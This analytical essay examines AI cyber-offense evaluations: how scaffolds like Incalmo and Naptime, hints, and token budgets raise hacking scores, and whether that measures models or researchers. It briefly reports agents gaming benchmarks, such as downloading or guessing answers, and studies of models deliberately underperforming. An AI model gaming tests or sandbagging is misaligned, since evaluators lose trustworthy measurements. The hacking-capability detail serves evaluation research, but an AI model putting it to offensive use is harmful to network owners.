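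Removing the five high-level tasks had the largest effect. No model succeeded in any network, even though the models could still query the two services and choose from 19 smaller actions that matched the tasks' building blocks, such as reading a file or exploiting Apache Struts. The ready-made Struts exploit already contains the hardest technical part of the break-in, so the exploits alone cannot explain Incalmo's success. The models apparently also needed the code that selected an exploit for each machine and combined the small actions into a complete step.

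In that ablation, however, the models could use only the 19 actions and had no command line. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had partly succeeded in one network with a command line but got nothing with the 19 actions. Some of the drop to zero may therefore come from this restriction rather than from the loss of the high-level tasks.

Hiding the two services from the model had a smaller effect. Incalmo succeeded in one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. The task agents could still query the services, so this result measures only what the model gained from consulting them directly, not how the whole system would perform without a record of the network.

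In three networks, the researchers replaced the coded task agents with agents driven by Claude Sonnet 3.5, which also did the planning. These agents had up to ten exchanges to complete each task. To move to another machine, for example, an agent had to write the exploit itself instead of taking one from the database. When the researchers replaced all the coded task agents, the system obtained nothing in any of the three networks. When they replaced one at a time, success depended on which one they replaced. With only the agent that moves between machines replaced, the system succeeded at least partly in all three networks. Sonnet 3.5 could therefore sometimes carry out this step without a ready-made exploit, as long as reliable code handled the other tasks.

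The way failures compound across steps may explain much of this pattern. Suppose an attack has four necessary steps, the model completes each one 60% of the time, and failures are independent. If the model handles one step and dependable code handles the other three, the attack works 60% of the time. If the model handles all four, it works only 13% of the time, and a real attack may repeat these steps on dozens of machines. The limit of ten exchanges per task may also have stopped the model before it could succeed on some tasks.

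The ablations indicate fairly clearly that these models decided which machine to scan, attack or search next, while human-written code did most of the rest. The models also made mistakes in those decisions. Sonnet 3.5 began its attack on the Equifax network by trying to gain higher privileges on a machine it already fully controlled. Claude Haiku 3.5 once infected all 15 web servers in a network twice, which took an extra 35 minutes. In four of the ten networks, the models obtained only some of the assets, often because they stopped after reaching one goal, although one of the services could have shown them further routes. Models have since become better at execution too, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 took data from the Equifax network without Incalmo in two of five trials.

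### "Minimal hand-holding"

In its own account of the ten-network results, published in June 2025, Anthropic says that models with Incalmo fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others with "minimal hand-holding". The prompts only introduced Incalmo, the scenario and the goal. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of the tooling "was built specifically with these research scenarios in mind" and that attacks on real networks would need new tools. These statements are compatible only if "hand-holding" means help in the prompt or during the run, because the models got a great deal of help from the code.

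The exploit database shows how closely that code fitted the test. It contained nine exploits, which Singer and colleagues describe as sufficient for MHBench. They limited the public version to flaws that occur in the benchmark, with good reason, since a larger collection would be more useful to real attackers. The limit also made the task easier, because Incalmo, unlike a Metasploit user, did not have to search through a large collection of irrelevant exploits.

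Anthropic compares Incalmo to a translator that converts the model's thoughts about an attack into computer commands. The comparison fits the scan better than the break-in. When the model names two machines and selects a move from one to the other, it does not specify how to exploit Struts, so Incalmo supplies the method rather than translating one.

Public accounts of the study divided the credit between the models and their tools differently. Carnegie Mellon's press release on Business Wire said language models could plan and execute sophisticated attacks "without human intervention". It described a model "autonomously exploiting vulnerabilities, installing malware, and exfiltrating data" in the Equifax network, although Incalmo's code performed all three steps at the model's request. The release did mention that "specialized agent frameworks" supported the models. Campus Technology's *Research*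 (2025) led with that support and reported that models were still far from executing real attacks without an abstraction layer such as Incalmo.

Before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic ran safety tests on them with a "specialized offensive cyber harness", which The Stack identified as Incalmo. A good result in such a test shows what an attacker with similar tools could do, but it doesn't show what the model could do without them.

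Singer and colleagues defend their design by arguing that expert red teams think in terms of tasks, such as reconnaissance and exploitation, and use established tools for each instead of improvising every command. An agent that must do everything from a command line therefore faces a harder job than a professional does. The researchers also stress that Incalmo can handle unfamiliar network layouts and attack routes, provided the flaws are publicly known. In the Equifax network, for instance, the model did not have the location of the credentials in advance.

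The comparison with human experts is a good reason to test the whole system with tools, but a weaker reason to credit the model. A professional who uses Metasploit still has to know which exploit fits the target, whereas Incalmo's code makes that choice.

The variety of the networks is also only partly reassuring. The ten in the earlier study include chains, stars and office-like networks with several departments, so the model had to find a new route through each. But their flaws varied much less. The same Struts flaw appears in seven of the ten, credentials in plain text files recur throughout, and the toolkit already contained the methods for getting from one machine to the next.

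### On a network nobody built for the test

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI penetration testing, concludes that benchmarks with several connected machines are still too small, too simple and too static to support general claims about large company networks. MHBench also had no active defenders until *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to two of its scenarios.

Incalmo had raised the number of successes on MHBench from three to 37, but it did worse than a general coding agent on a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) report that test in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. With GPT-5 as its model, Incalmo stalled during the early exploration and found nothing, which the researchers blame on its "rigid task graph". The coding agent, Codex,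 used the same model on the same networks and submitted seven findings, four of them valid. ARTEMIS, a scaffold that Lin and colleagues had built themselves, submitted eleven with GPT-5, six of them valid.

This evidence is limited and comes from the developers of a competing scaffold. Incalmo accepted only the list of targets, whereas Codex and ARTEMIS also received fuller instructions. Network size may also have mattered, because Singer and colleagues had used a simple search for attack routes that they considered adequate for hundreds of machines, not thousands. Whatever the cause, design choices that worked well on the benchmark did not carry over to a much larger and less orderly network.

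Lin and colleagues concluded that ARTEMIS was held back mainly by failing to recognise flaws, rather than by a lack of skill in exploiting them. They gave it hints, at five levels of detail, about four flaws that human testers had found and it had missed. It found each flaw with at least one of the hints. Incalmo's code can match a machine's flaws to exploits for the model, but only if someone has already added the right exploit to its database.

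## Why do evaluators say that strong elicitation reveals what a model can already do?

Many people who test AI systems for safety argue that prompts, tools and scaffolds only bring out an ability the model already had. They put a lot of work into these before a test because they worry about attackers who could help a model in similar ways. ARTEMIS, for example, needed hints to find the four flaws it had missed. That could mean it lacked the ability to find them, but an attacker who gave it similar hints could have got the same result.

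### The argument from the purpose of the test

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people could make it do. A test with a simple prompt shows this only if the model succeeds. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but the prompt may also have been bad or the agent may have run out of steps. Leaving aside luck and cheating, the score is therefore a lower bound, and the model may be able to do much more.

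After a model's release, many more people start looking for better prompts and tools, and they can continue for years. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that a developer probably cannot imitate the whole machine-learning research community. It suggests that developers forecast improvements in prompts and tools, and monitor them by repeating their elicitation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, third parties have already used scaffolding to show greater hacking ability in some models than tests before release had measured.

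Evaluators conclude that they should elicit a model's abilities as strongly as they can before release, so that outsiders have less left to discover. Underestimating a model can also do more harm than overestimating it. An overestimate may lead the company to delay or restrict a useful product, while an underestimate may lead it to release something dangerous, and it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

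### The highest score over which set-ups?

This argument treats capability as a maximum. Let *p*(*M*, *s*) be the share of tasks that model *M* solves with set-up *s*, which includes the prompt, tools, scaffold, budget and number of attempts. Let *S* be the collection of set-ups that the evaluator permits. The model's capability relative to *S* is then

*C*(*M*, *S*) = the maximum of *p*(*M*, *s*) over all set-ups *s* in *S*.

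*C* is a maximum, so testing any one permitted set-up gives a lower bound on it, apart from random error. Permitting more set-ups can raise *C* but never lower it. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes work on elicitation and scaffolding as an attempt to measure "upper-bound capabilities". Evaluators can try only some of the set-ups, though, so their results give a lower bound on that limit.

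The answer also depends heavily on *S*. Suppose an agent with only a web address and a command line gets the flag from the library site in 20% of its runs. If *S* also includes a guide to common web flaws, the figure might rise to 60%. If *S* includes a prompt with the number of the administrator's booking and an instruction to open it, almost any model that can send a web request will score 100%. That score is correct under the definition, but we learn nothing interesting about the model from it.

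So *S* needs a limit on how much help it allows. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) propose that a model has a capability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability itself. For translating single words from French to English, for example, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. This rule excludes the prompt with the booking number, but it does not settle whether the guide to web flaws is allowed, because the guide gives more help than encouragement would and less than a dictionary would.

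The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) suggest in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They treat the scaffold as a background condition of the test rather than as part of the model. They also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For instance, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create malware itself. Much of the safety argument is about people using a model in this way, while "latent capability" refers to what the model itself can do.

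### The claim about training compute

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced its checklist for elicitation experiments in July 2025, it argued that without elicitation, evaluators may seriously underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get from a model. It also wanted to use elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. It hoped, too, that eliciting today's models well would be an inexpensive way to preview what later models will do.

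To support this case, AISI wrote that research indicates elicitation can improve performance as much as increasing training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) five to twenty times. The figures match those in a 2023 survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which is very probably AISI's source.

Davidson and colleagues compared techniques that researchers had tested on different tasks. They asked how much more compute a developer would have needed to reach the same score without the technique. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it needs compute *C′* to match that score, the "compute-equivalent gain" is *C′*/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3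 on several tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

The survey found gains above five for most techniques and above 20 for some. These are two thresholds, so the survey does not support describing the gains as "between five and twenty". Many of its figures are lower bounds, and a few are far higher than 20, including one above 3,900 for training a model to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues consider that estimate too optimistic because the training directly optimised the quality they measured.

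The number is also weak evidence about hacking. The survey includes no new experiments. It uses published results on tasks such as answering questions, mathematics and programming, and it warns that researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their methods look good. It treats the measure as meaningless for many agent scaffolds, because a bare language model cannot run code or browse the web however much compute went into its training. Some of the techniques also go beyond bringing out an existing ability. One gain of about ten came from training a small model on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is closer to teaching.

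Whatever the exact number, they recommend that safety evaluators test with the best available enhancements, treat the result as a lower bound and add a safety buffer, so that precautions start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of its attempts.

### Hacking scores that turned out too low

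Several studies from 2024 and 2025 address hacking directly. Their scores are out of date because the models they tested have long been superseded. In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking exercises, which take a skilled person up to 12 hours. The older studies still show how much a set-up can limit a model's score.

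In early 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, whose tests included finding and exploiting memory flaws in small programs. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the flaw. The model could not write out any reasoning, run the program or try again. All the models did badly, and Meta concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

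Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought these conditions were unrealistically hard. Their system, Project Naptime, let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check its answer. They reported that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the harder memory corruption tests.

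They also published enough detail to show where the gains came from. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no tools | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Best of 20 answers, no tools | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| One attempt with Naptime | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Best of 20 attempts with Naptime | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

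On buffer overflows, most of the improvement came from the tools and the space to reason. This is plausible because the original test partly measured mental arithmetic, so a model could understand a flaw and still fail by converting a number incorrectly. On memory corruption, a single attempt with Naptime was hardly better than a single answer without it. The large gain appeared only when the model had both tools and many attempts.

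The rise from 0.24 to 0.76 has other causes too. The 0.24 was a different model's score, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32 just by adding a program that detects crashes more consistently. They then noticed that some tasks had an unintended easy solution, and when they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 Naptime attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Naptime still raised the score on the corrected tasks from 0.32 to 0.55, with 20 attempts in each case.

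Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, found a similar pattern on InterCode-CTF, a collection of 100 capture-the-flag exercises at high-school level. In earlier work, GPT-4 solved 40% of them in the original study, Google DeepMind reported 29% for Gemini 1.0, and a specialised scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72%. Palisade's *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% with a much simpler design and up to five attempts per task.

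These percentages are not directly comparable. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks, most of which depended on web pages that no longer existed, and their agent solved 81 of the remaining 85. If EnIGMA failed on all 15, its 72 successes would be 85% of the rest. A fairer comparison keeps the model and tasks the same. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks with ten attempts each in a set-up close to the original, and 79 with five attempts in Palisade's final design.

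Most of Palisade's changes were ordinary. The original set-up stopped an agent after ten actions, and agents often found the flag but had no action left to submit it. It also showed them only their last five actions and cut off long outputs. Turtayev and colleagues relaxed these limits, made the model write a thought before each action and added a planning step. They also installed programs that the model had already tried to use. This last change fits the idea of latent capability well, because the model had chosen the tools itself and the researchers only made them available.

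The 95% still overstates what Palisade demonstrated. The researchers improved their agent while watching it work on the same tasks they used for the final score, which risks overfitting. The models had probably also seen some solutions in training. One agent guessed flags from other tasks, and when Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Turtayev and colleagues thought seven of those nine tasks were simply easy, but they could not rule out memorisation.

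Palisade then invited other people to do the elicitation. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two public contests, held in March 2025, in which AI agents competed with human teams. Palisade had set the difficulty of the first contest so that its own agent from the earlier study would solve about half of the 20 challenges. That agent solved 14, while four of the other six solved 19. One of the four had taken its developers about 500 hours to build, and another had taken 17 hours. A third was Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest. The contest could not show whether the extra hours had produced a better agent, because the leading agents were all one challenge short of a perfect score. Palisade would still have underestimated AI agents if it had relied on its own design, although the agents also used different models.

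In the second contest, the 500-hour system solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's version of Claude Code solved only five. Petrov and Volkov blame the low score on their own set-up, which could not properly connect to other machines, as about two thirds of the challenges required. The score was therefore a poor measure of Claude's hacking ability.

### More tokens, but no more hints

In all these studies, people changed the prompts or tools, so their own knowledge may have contributed to the results. Raising the token budget is a cleaner test because it only lets the agent work for longer. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported such an experiment, run with the security company Irregular. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt with the larger budget cost about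 $10 on average and never more than $60, which an attacker could likely afford.

Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. With the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, which suggests that the ability to use the extra time comes from the model. The scaffold also played some part, since AISI gave the agents a tool that condensed their history so they could keep track of long runs. AISI says it cannot exactly separate the contributions of scaffold and model.

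AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, argues that the final score is only a lower bound if the success rate is still rising when the test stops. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled human about two hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens extended this to tasks that take about 14 hours. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

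AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same relationship for seven models tested on two simulated networks, one belonging to a company and one controlling industrial equipment, with no plateau at the budgets tried. On a test of medical conversations, though, all the models stopped improving within their usual budgets. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs.

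Even here, *S* needs a limit. With an unlimited budget, an agent could eventually guess any password, which wouldn't demonstrate skill. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls as a larger budget allows more successes, then rises once the extra money mostly prolongs hopeless attempts.

### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

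When elicitation raises a hacking score, evaluators have no independent measure of how capable the model was beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. One model could write good code with the password, but without it produced the poor code of a model with about a seventh of its parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning (training the model a little further).

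On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good example often recovered most of the lost performance. A model cannot learn to program from one solved problem, so it must already have had the ability. Examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

Elicitation could also fall short. Examples written by a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden ability, however many the researchers used. When they had no good examples, rewarding correct answers often worked for programming but did poorly in mathematics, because the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward. An evaluator who had tried only these methods would have reported too low a score.

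This is good evidence that models can have abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and that a little training can restore them. It is less helpful for judging hacking scaffolds, because none of the tasks involved hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues also say that tools can expand what a model can do, and their experiments do not address that effect.

Abilities that researchers hide on purpose may also be unusually easy to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, warns of this in its own successes with password-locked models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting and further training easily unlock earlier models of this kind, and describes models that resist both better. It adds that training a model to hide an ability can also destroy it, so researchers must check that the ability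 is still there.

Hacking tests have no password that reveals the right answer, but running a weaker model in the same scaffold gives a rough check on whether the scaffold contains the solution. If it does, the weaker model should do well too. In the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with 20 simple answers and 0.21 with 20 attempts in Naptime, while GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.20 to 1.00, so Naptime alone was not enough to solve these tasks. Incalmo does less well on this check, since small models with it usually beat larger models without it. A weak model may fail only because it cannot operate the tools, so the check can make a scaffold look less helpful than it is.

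### What follows from a success

A success under strong elicitation shows that the model can complete the task with the evaluators' scaffold and prompts, but not that it would have succeeded without them or that it contributed more to the result than they did.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, distinguishes two success rates for a step that depends on earlier ones. A model's "natural capability" is its success rate when researchers supply none of the earlier steps, and its "intrinsic capability" is its success rate when they supply those steps correctly. In Fang and colleagues' study, GPT-4's 87% with the vulnerability descriptions is closer to an intrinsic capability for exploiting flaws, while its 7% without them is closer to a natural one. Both figures are useful, but someone who reports only the 87% as what the model "can already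 do" leaves out that the model was given the descriptions.

An evaluator can answer that how much of the result is human work hardly matters when deciding whether to release a model, because the danger is real if attackers can supply the same help. That is a good reason for caution, but in Harding and Sharadin's terms it supports a claim about people using the model rather than about the model's own ability.

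The claim that elicitation reveals what a model can already do is most convincing when the help contained no information about the solution, as with a few more actions for submitting the flag, a working network connection or a larger token budget. It is much less convincing when the scaffold chooses and runs the exploits, as Incalmo does. Google DeepMind's framework nevertheless lists Incalmo among the scaffolds that researchers use for elicitation, alongside others that do much less.

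Some help is harder to classify. In the buffer overflow tests, Glazunov and Brand added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to find a vulnerability in the program and exploit it to get the full score. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The sentence might only have explained the task, which Meta's original prompt had left unclear, and any attacker would give that instruction. But it also revealed that the program had a vulnerability. Every program in the test had one, but an attacker facing real software usually doesn't know whether there is one to find.

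Even after a great deal of elicitation, a failure may not mean that the model lacks the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this is difficult to prove, because a prompt that nobody has found might still bring the capability out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise states that the worst behaviour found in a test is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm, and that established methods cannot provide high-confidence assurances about that harm. More elicitation makes a low score more reassuring, but how much more depends on how well the evaluators searched.

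## When does a result measure the researchers' skill instead?

Strong elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating a model. It can also lead them to overestimate the model, because people who know the tasks can solve the hardest part themselves and put the solution into the prompt or workflow.

### The case against crediting the model

Hacking tasks are especially prone to this problem because much of their difficulty often lies in thinking of one idea. On the library site, a sentence about booking numbers can give the agent that idea. If the researchers write a similar sentence for every other site in the test, the agent will score close to 100% even though the model found none of the flaws itself.

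*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about agent benchmarks in general. Such benchmarks typically have only a few hundred tasks, so developers can program knowledge of the tasks directly into an agent. In principle, a lookup table of tasks and answers could get full marks on many of them. Kapoor and colleagues consider this much more serious than answers leaking into training data, because training only exposes the model to the answers.

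*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states the argument most directly. Its test consists of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The test is meant to measure the general intelligence of AI models, not "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for the games. To show what preparation can do, the organisers released a scaffold that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. For the official ranking, they use no scaffold, give every model the same short prompt and leave out the public games.

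They also distinguish two kinds of overfitting. It is task-specific if someone builds or adjusts the agent using knowledge of the games it will be scored on. It is domain-specific if the agent contains strategies for that type of game, even if its developers never saw the games in the test. In hacking, a line about booking numbers would be task-specific. A workflow that compares what two accounts can see would be domain-specific, since it would help on many new sites but only with one family of flaws. Mayoral-Vilches makes a similar argument when he objects that people had written XBOW's prompts and guided its decisions.

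Researchers can overfit a prompt without meaning to, because each correction they make after a failed run may sound like ordinary advice. After twenty rounds, they may not know how much of the solution they have written into the prompt.

Sometimes the help is much cruder than a tuned prompt. Terminal-Bench's maintainers count it as cheating if a developer gives an agent "task-specific information". They removed one agent from their leaderboard because its program contained encrypted solutions, and another because its set-up included each task's test files. The second agent's developers said they had included the files by accident.

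ForgeCode, which led the leaderboard with 81.8%, is harder to classify. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, found that instruction files in its scaffold contained the exact answers to two tasks. When they replaced the runs that mentioned such a file with the results of the next-best agent using the same model, the score fell to 71.7%, which would have put ForgeCode in 14th place. Stein and colleagues blame the developers for giving the model the answers. According to the Terminal-Bench team, the agent writes the file itself at the start of a run, and in several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet. The affected results are invalid on either account, but people supplied the answers only if the first is correct.

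### Four tests for the boundary

Most help is less blatant than a stored answer, but four questions can show whether a result measures the researchers' skill or the agent's. Did people write the help before or after they saw the tasks? Does the help contain a step of the solution, such as the location of the flaw or the input that exploits it? Does it also work on unseen tasks? And, as in the earlier check with weaker models, does the result still depend on which model the agent uses?

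| Help | Timing: written after seeing the tasks? | Content: a step of the solution? | Transfer: useful on unseen tasks? | Model: does the choice still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell access | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Do not give up" | Usually not | No | Probably | Yes |
| A list of flaw types | Depends on who chose the types | Partly | Yes, if the flaw is on the list | Yes |
| A hint for one challenge | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Often |
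| A hand-written attack module | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, against the same flaw | Much less |

Shell access passes every test for separating the model's skill from the researchers', but models differ in how well they use it. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) compared running each command separately with keeping one terminal session open, using *Cybench*, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. The open session raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. GPT-4o often left out the line break that submits a command.

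The instruction "Do not give up" contains no knowledge of hacking, so it passes the content test. It can fail the timing test if the researchers add it after watching the agent quit. The same is true of the higher action limit that Palisade Research introduced after its agents ran out of actions when they had already found the flag. Both changes seem legitimate, but help written after seeing the tasks might contain part of a solution, so someone has to check whether it does.

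A change can also have a large effect without containing any hint. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), a set of 15 hacking challenges, reports that GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in the XML data format than in JSON. The size of an improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much human insight went into it.

The content test gives no clear answer for a list of flaw types. A standard list of 40 types, written by people who had never seen the test, gives the agent little information about any one site. If the researchers delete the 36 types that don't occur in the test, the wording of the other four stays the same, but the agent has far fewer types to check for. However, when Kang and colleagues gave their data-selection agents a list of possible strategies, the agents still mostly made small adjustments within one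 strategy. The rule that made them adapt published methods changed their behaviour much more. If hacking agents behave similarly, a workflow could contribute more than a list, even if the list contains more facts.

The content test and the model test often disagree when evaluators give the agent a hint for one challenge. In the one-day study, the choice of model and the CVE descriptions both made a large difference to the results. Passing the model test shows that the model contributed something, but people may still have contributed a lot.

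Attack modules are the most disputed case. Metasploit's modules existed before most of the tests that use them, and they work on any unseen server with the right flaw. They therefore pass the timing and transfer tests, but each module contains the exploit itself. When modules also choose the exploit, as in Incalmo, even the difference between strong and weak models becomes fairly small.

These disagreements arise partly because the tests are relevant to different claims. The content test matters most when deciding how much credit the model deserves, because help that contains the solution is human problem-solving, no matter how early people wrote it or how widely it works. To predict how the whole system would do against other targets, the transfer test is the most useful, and a good attack module deserves its high score.

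### How choosing the best prompt raises a score

A score can rise during tuning even if the prompt gets no better. Suppose researchers write ten equally good prompts for a test of 15 tasks, and the agent has a 40% chance of solving each task with any of them. A single run will solve six tasks on average, but by chance some runs will solve four and others eight. If the researchers run each prompt once and report the best result, they will report 8.9 tasks on average, or just under 60%. The extra nearly 20 percentage points come from luck, not from the model's ability or the researchers' skill.

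For *n* tasks that each have the same probability *p* of success, the expected best of ten runs is roughly

*p* + 1.54 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard deviation of the score in a single run, and the highest of ten random results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The gain shrinks only slowly as the number of tasks grows. With 104 tasks and a probability of 0.67, which match the size of the XBOW benchmark and Codex's score on it, choosing the best of ten still adds about seven points.

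Seven points is probably too high for that agent, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent solves some nearly every time and others almost never, and those tasks add little random variation. If Codex had the same 67% chance of solving each of the 104 tasks, about 46 should have had different outcomes in its two runs, but only 22 did. Using 22 instead of 46, the estimated gain from choosing the best of ten is about five points, which is still enough to change the order of two similar agents.

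Researchers can remove this gain by running the winning prompt again. In the example, its average falls back to 40%, whether they use the same 15 tasks or new ones of equal difficulty. New tasks also remove the benefit of any hints fitted to the old ones. If the score falls when the researchers repeat the same tasks, luck probably raised the first score. If it stays up on those tasks but falls on comparable new ones, they have probably fitted the prompt to the old tasks.

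Choosing a prompt separately for every task has a much larger effect. With ten equally good prompts and independent attempts, at least one prompt succeeds on more than 99% of the tasks. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* likewise tested 14 models in 80 set-ups, kept the best set-up for each model on each challenge, and counted a model as capable of a challenge if any attempt in any set-up succeeded. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do at least once, much like pass@k with a large *k*, but the result isn't comparable with a score from a single prompt. 3CB also ruled out "excessive hints", but let each challenge's designer decide what counted as excessive.

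### How much the hints in Cybench helped

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of hints by running each model with and without a series of intermediate questions, which they call subtasks. One task is a login page protected by a one-time password. In the unguided version, the agent receives the site's files and has to get the flag. In the guided version, it first has to identify the file that contains the account credentials, then the file with the flaw in the password check, the operator at fault, the type of value that gets past the check, and finally the flag. The agent learns from the questions that the files contain credentials and that the password check has a flaw, but it has to find the answers itself.

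The effect was surprisingly small. These are the numbers of tasks, out of 40, that each model solved in a single attempt:

| Model | Without subtasks | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |

Altogether, the eight models solved 31 tasks without the hints and 35 with them. Four models did better with the hints and three did worse. Most of the differences are one task, which could easily be chance.

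Zhang and colleagues then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts in each of four scaffolds. This time hints never lowered a score. In the scaffold with the open terminal session, they raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 20% to 27.5% and GPT-4o's from 10% to 20%. No model solved a task without hints that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used hints to solve one that had taken more than two hours.

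Comparing guided and unguided agents does not isolate the effect of the hints, because the agents also had different action limits. An unguided agent had 15 actions for the whole task, while a guided one had five for each question. On a task with five questions, the guided agent could take 25 actions in total but only five on the final question. That tighter limit at the end may explain why some models did worse with guidance.

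The models from 2024 are long out of date, but comparing Cybench with the one-day study is still useful. In the one-day study, CVE descriptions raised GPT-4's success rate by 80 percentage points, far more than the subtasks did for any model in Cybench. A hint helps a lot if it supplies what the model lacks, and in Cybench the models often lacked the skill to carry out the attack. On the hardest task, the subtasks pointed to the right type of attack, but no model could execute it. Evaluators therefore can't judge how much of a result a hint explains just by reading the hint, and have to run the test without it.

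### Tasks that the developers have not seen

Held-out tasks are the most direct check on whether developers have fitted an agent to a test. Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that only five had suitable held-out material or a plan to add it. Seven had none and no sign of a plan to add any.

Kapoor and colleagues propose that the broader the claim, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those that developers can see. For a claim about booking sites with missing permission checks, a few new booking sites would be enough. A claim about hacking web applications in general needs held-out tasks with kinds of flaws that were absent from the tasks developers could see when they wrote the prompts.

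Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, an agent that led the leaderboard of WebArena, a test of everyday tasks on copies of well-known websites. STeP completed 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for tasks in the test. For instance, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added a set ending to the web address. This would fail if the site changed its addresses, and it would be useless on a different site. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the design suited the developers' aim of handling a known set of tasks, but it would be a mistake to read the score as a measure of how well the agent uses the web.

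The four 3CB challenges that the team kept unpublished can reveal whether future models have memorised the public ones, but they do not show how much the team's tuning affected the scores, because the team chose the best set-ups for those four as well.

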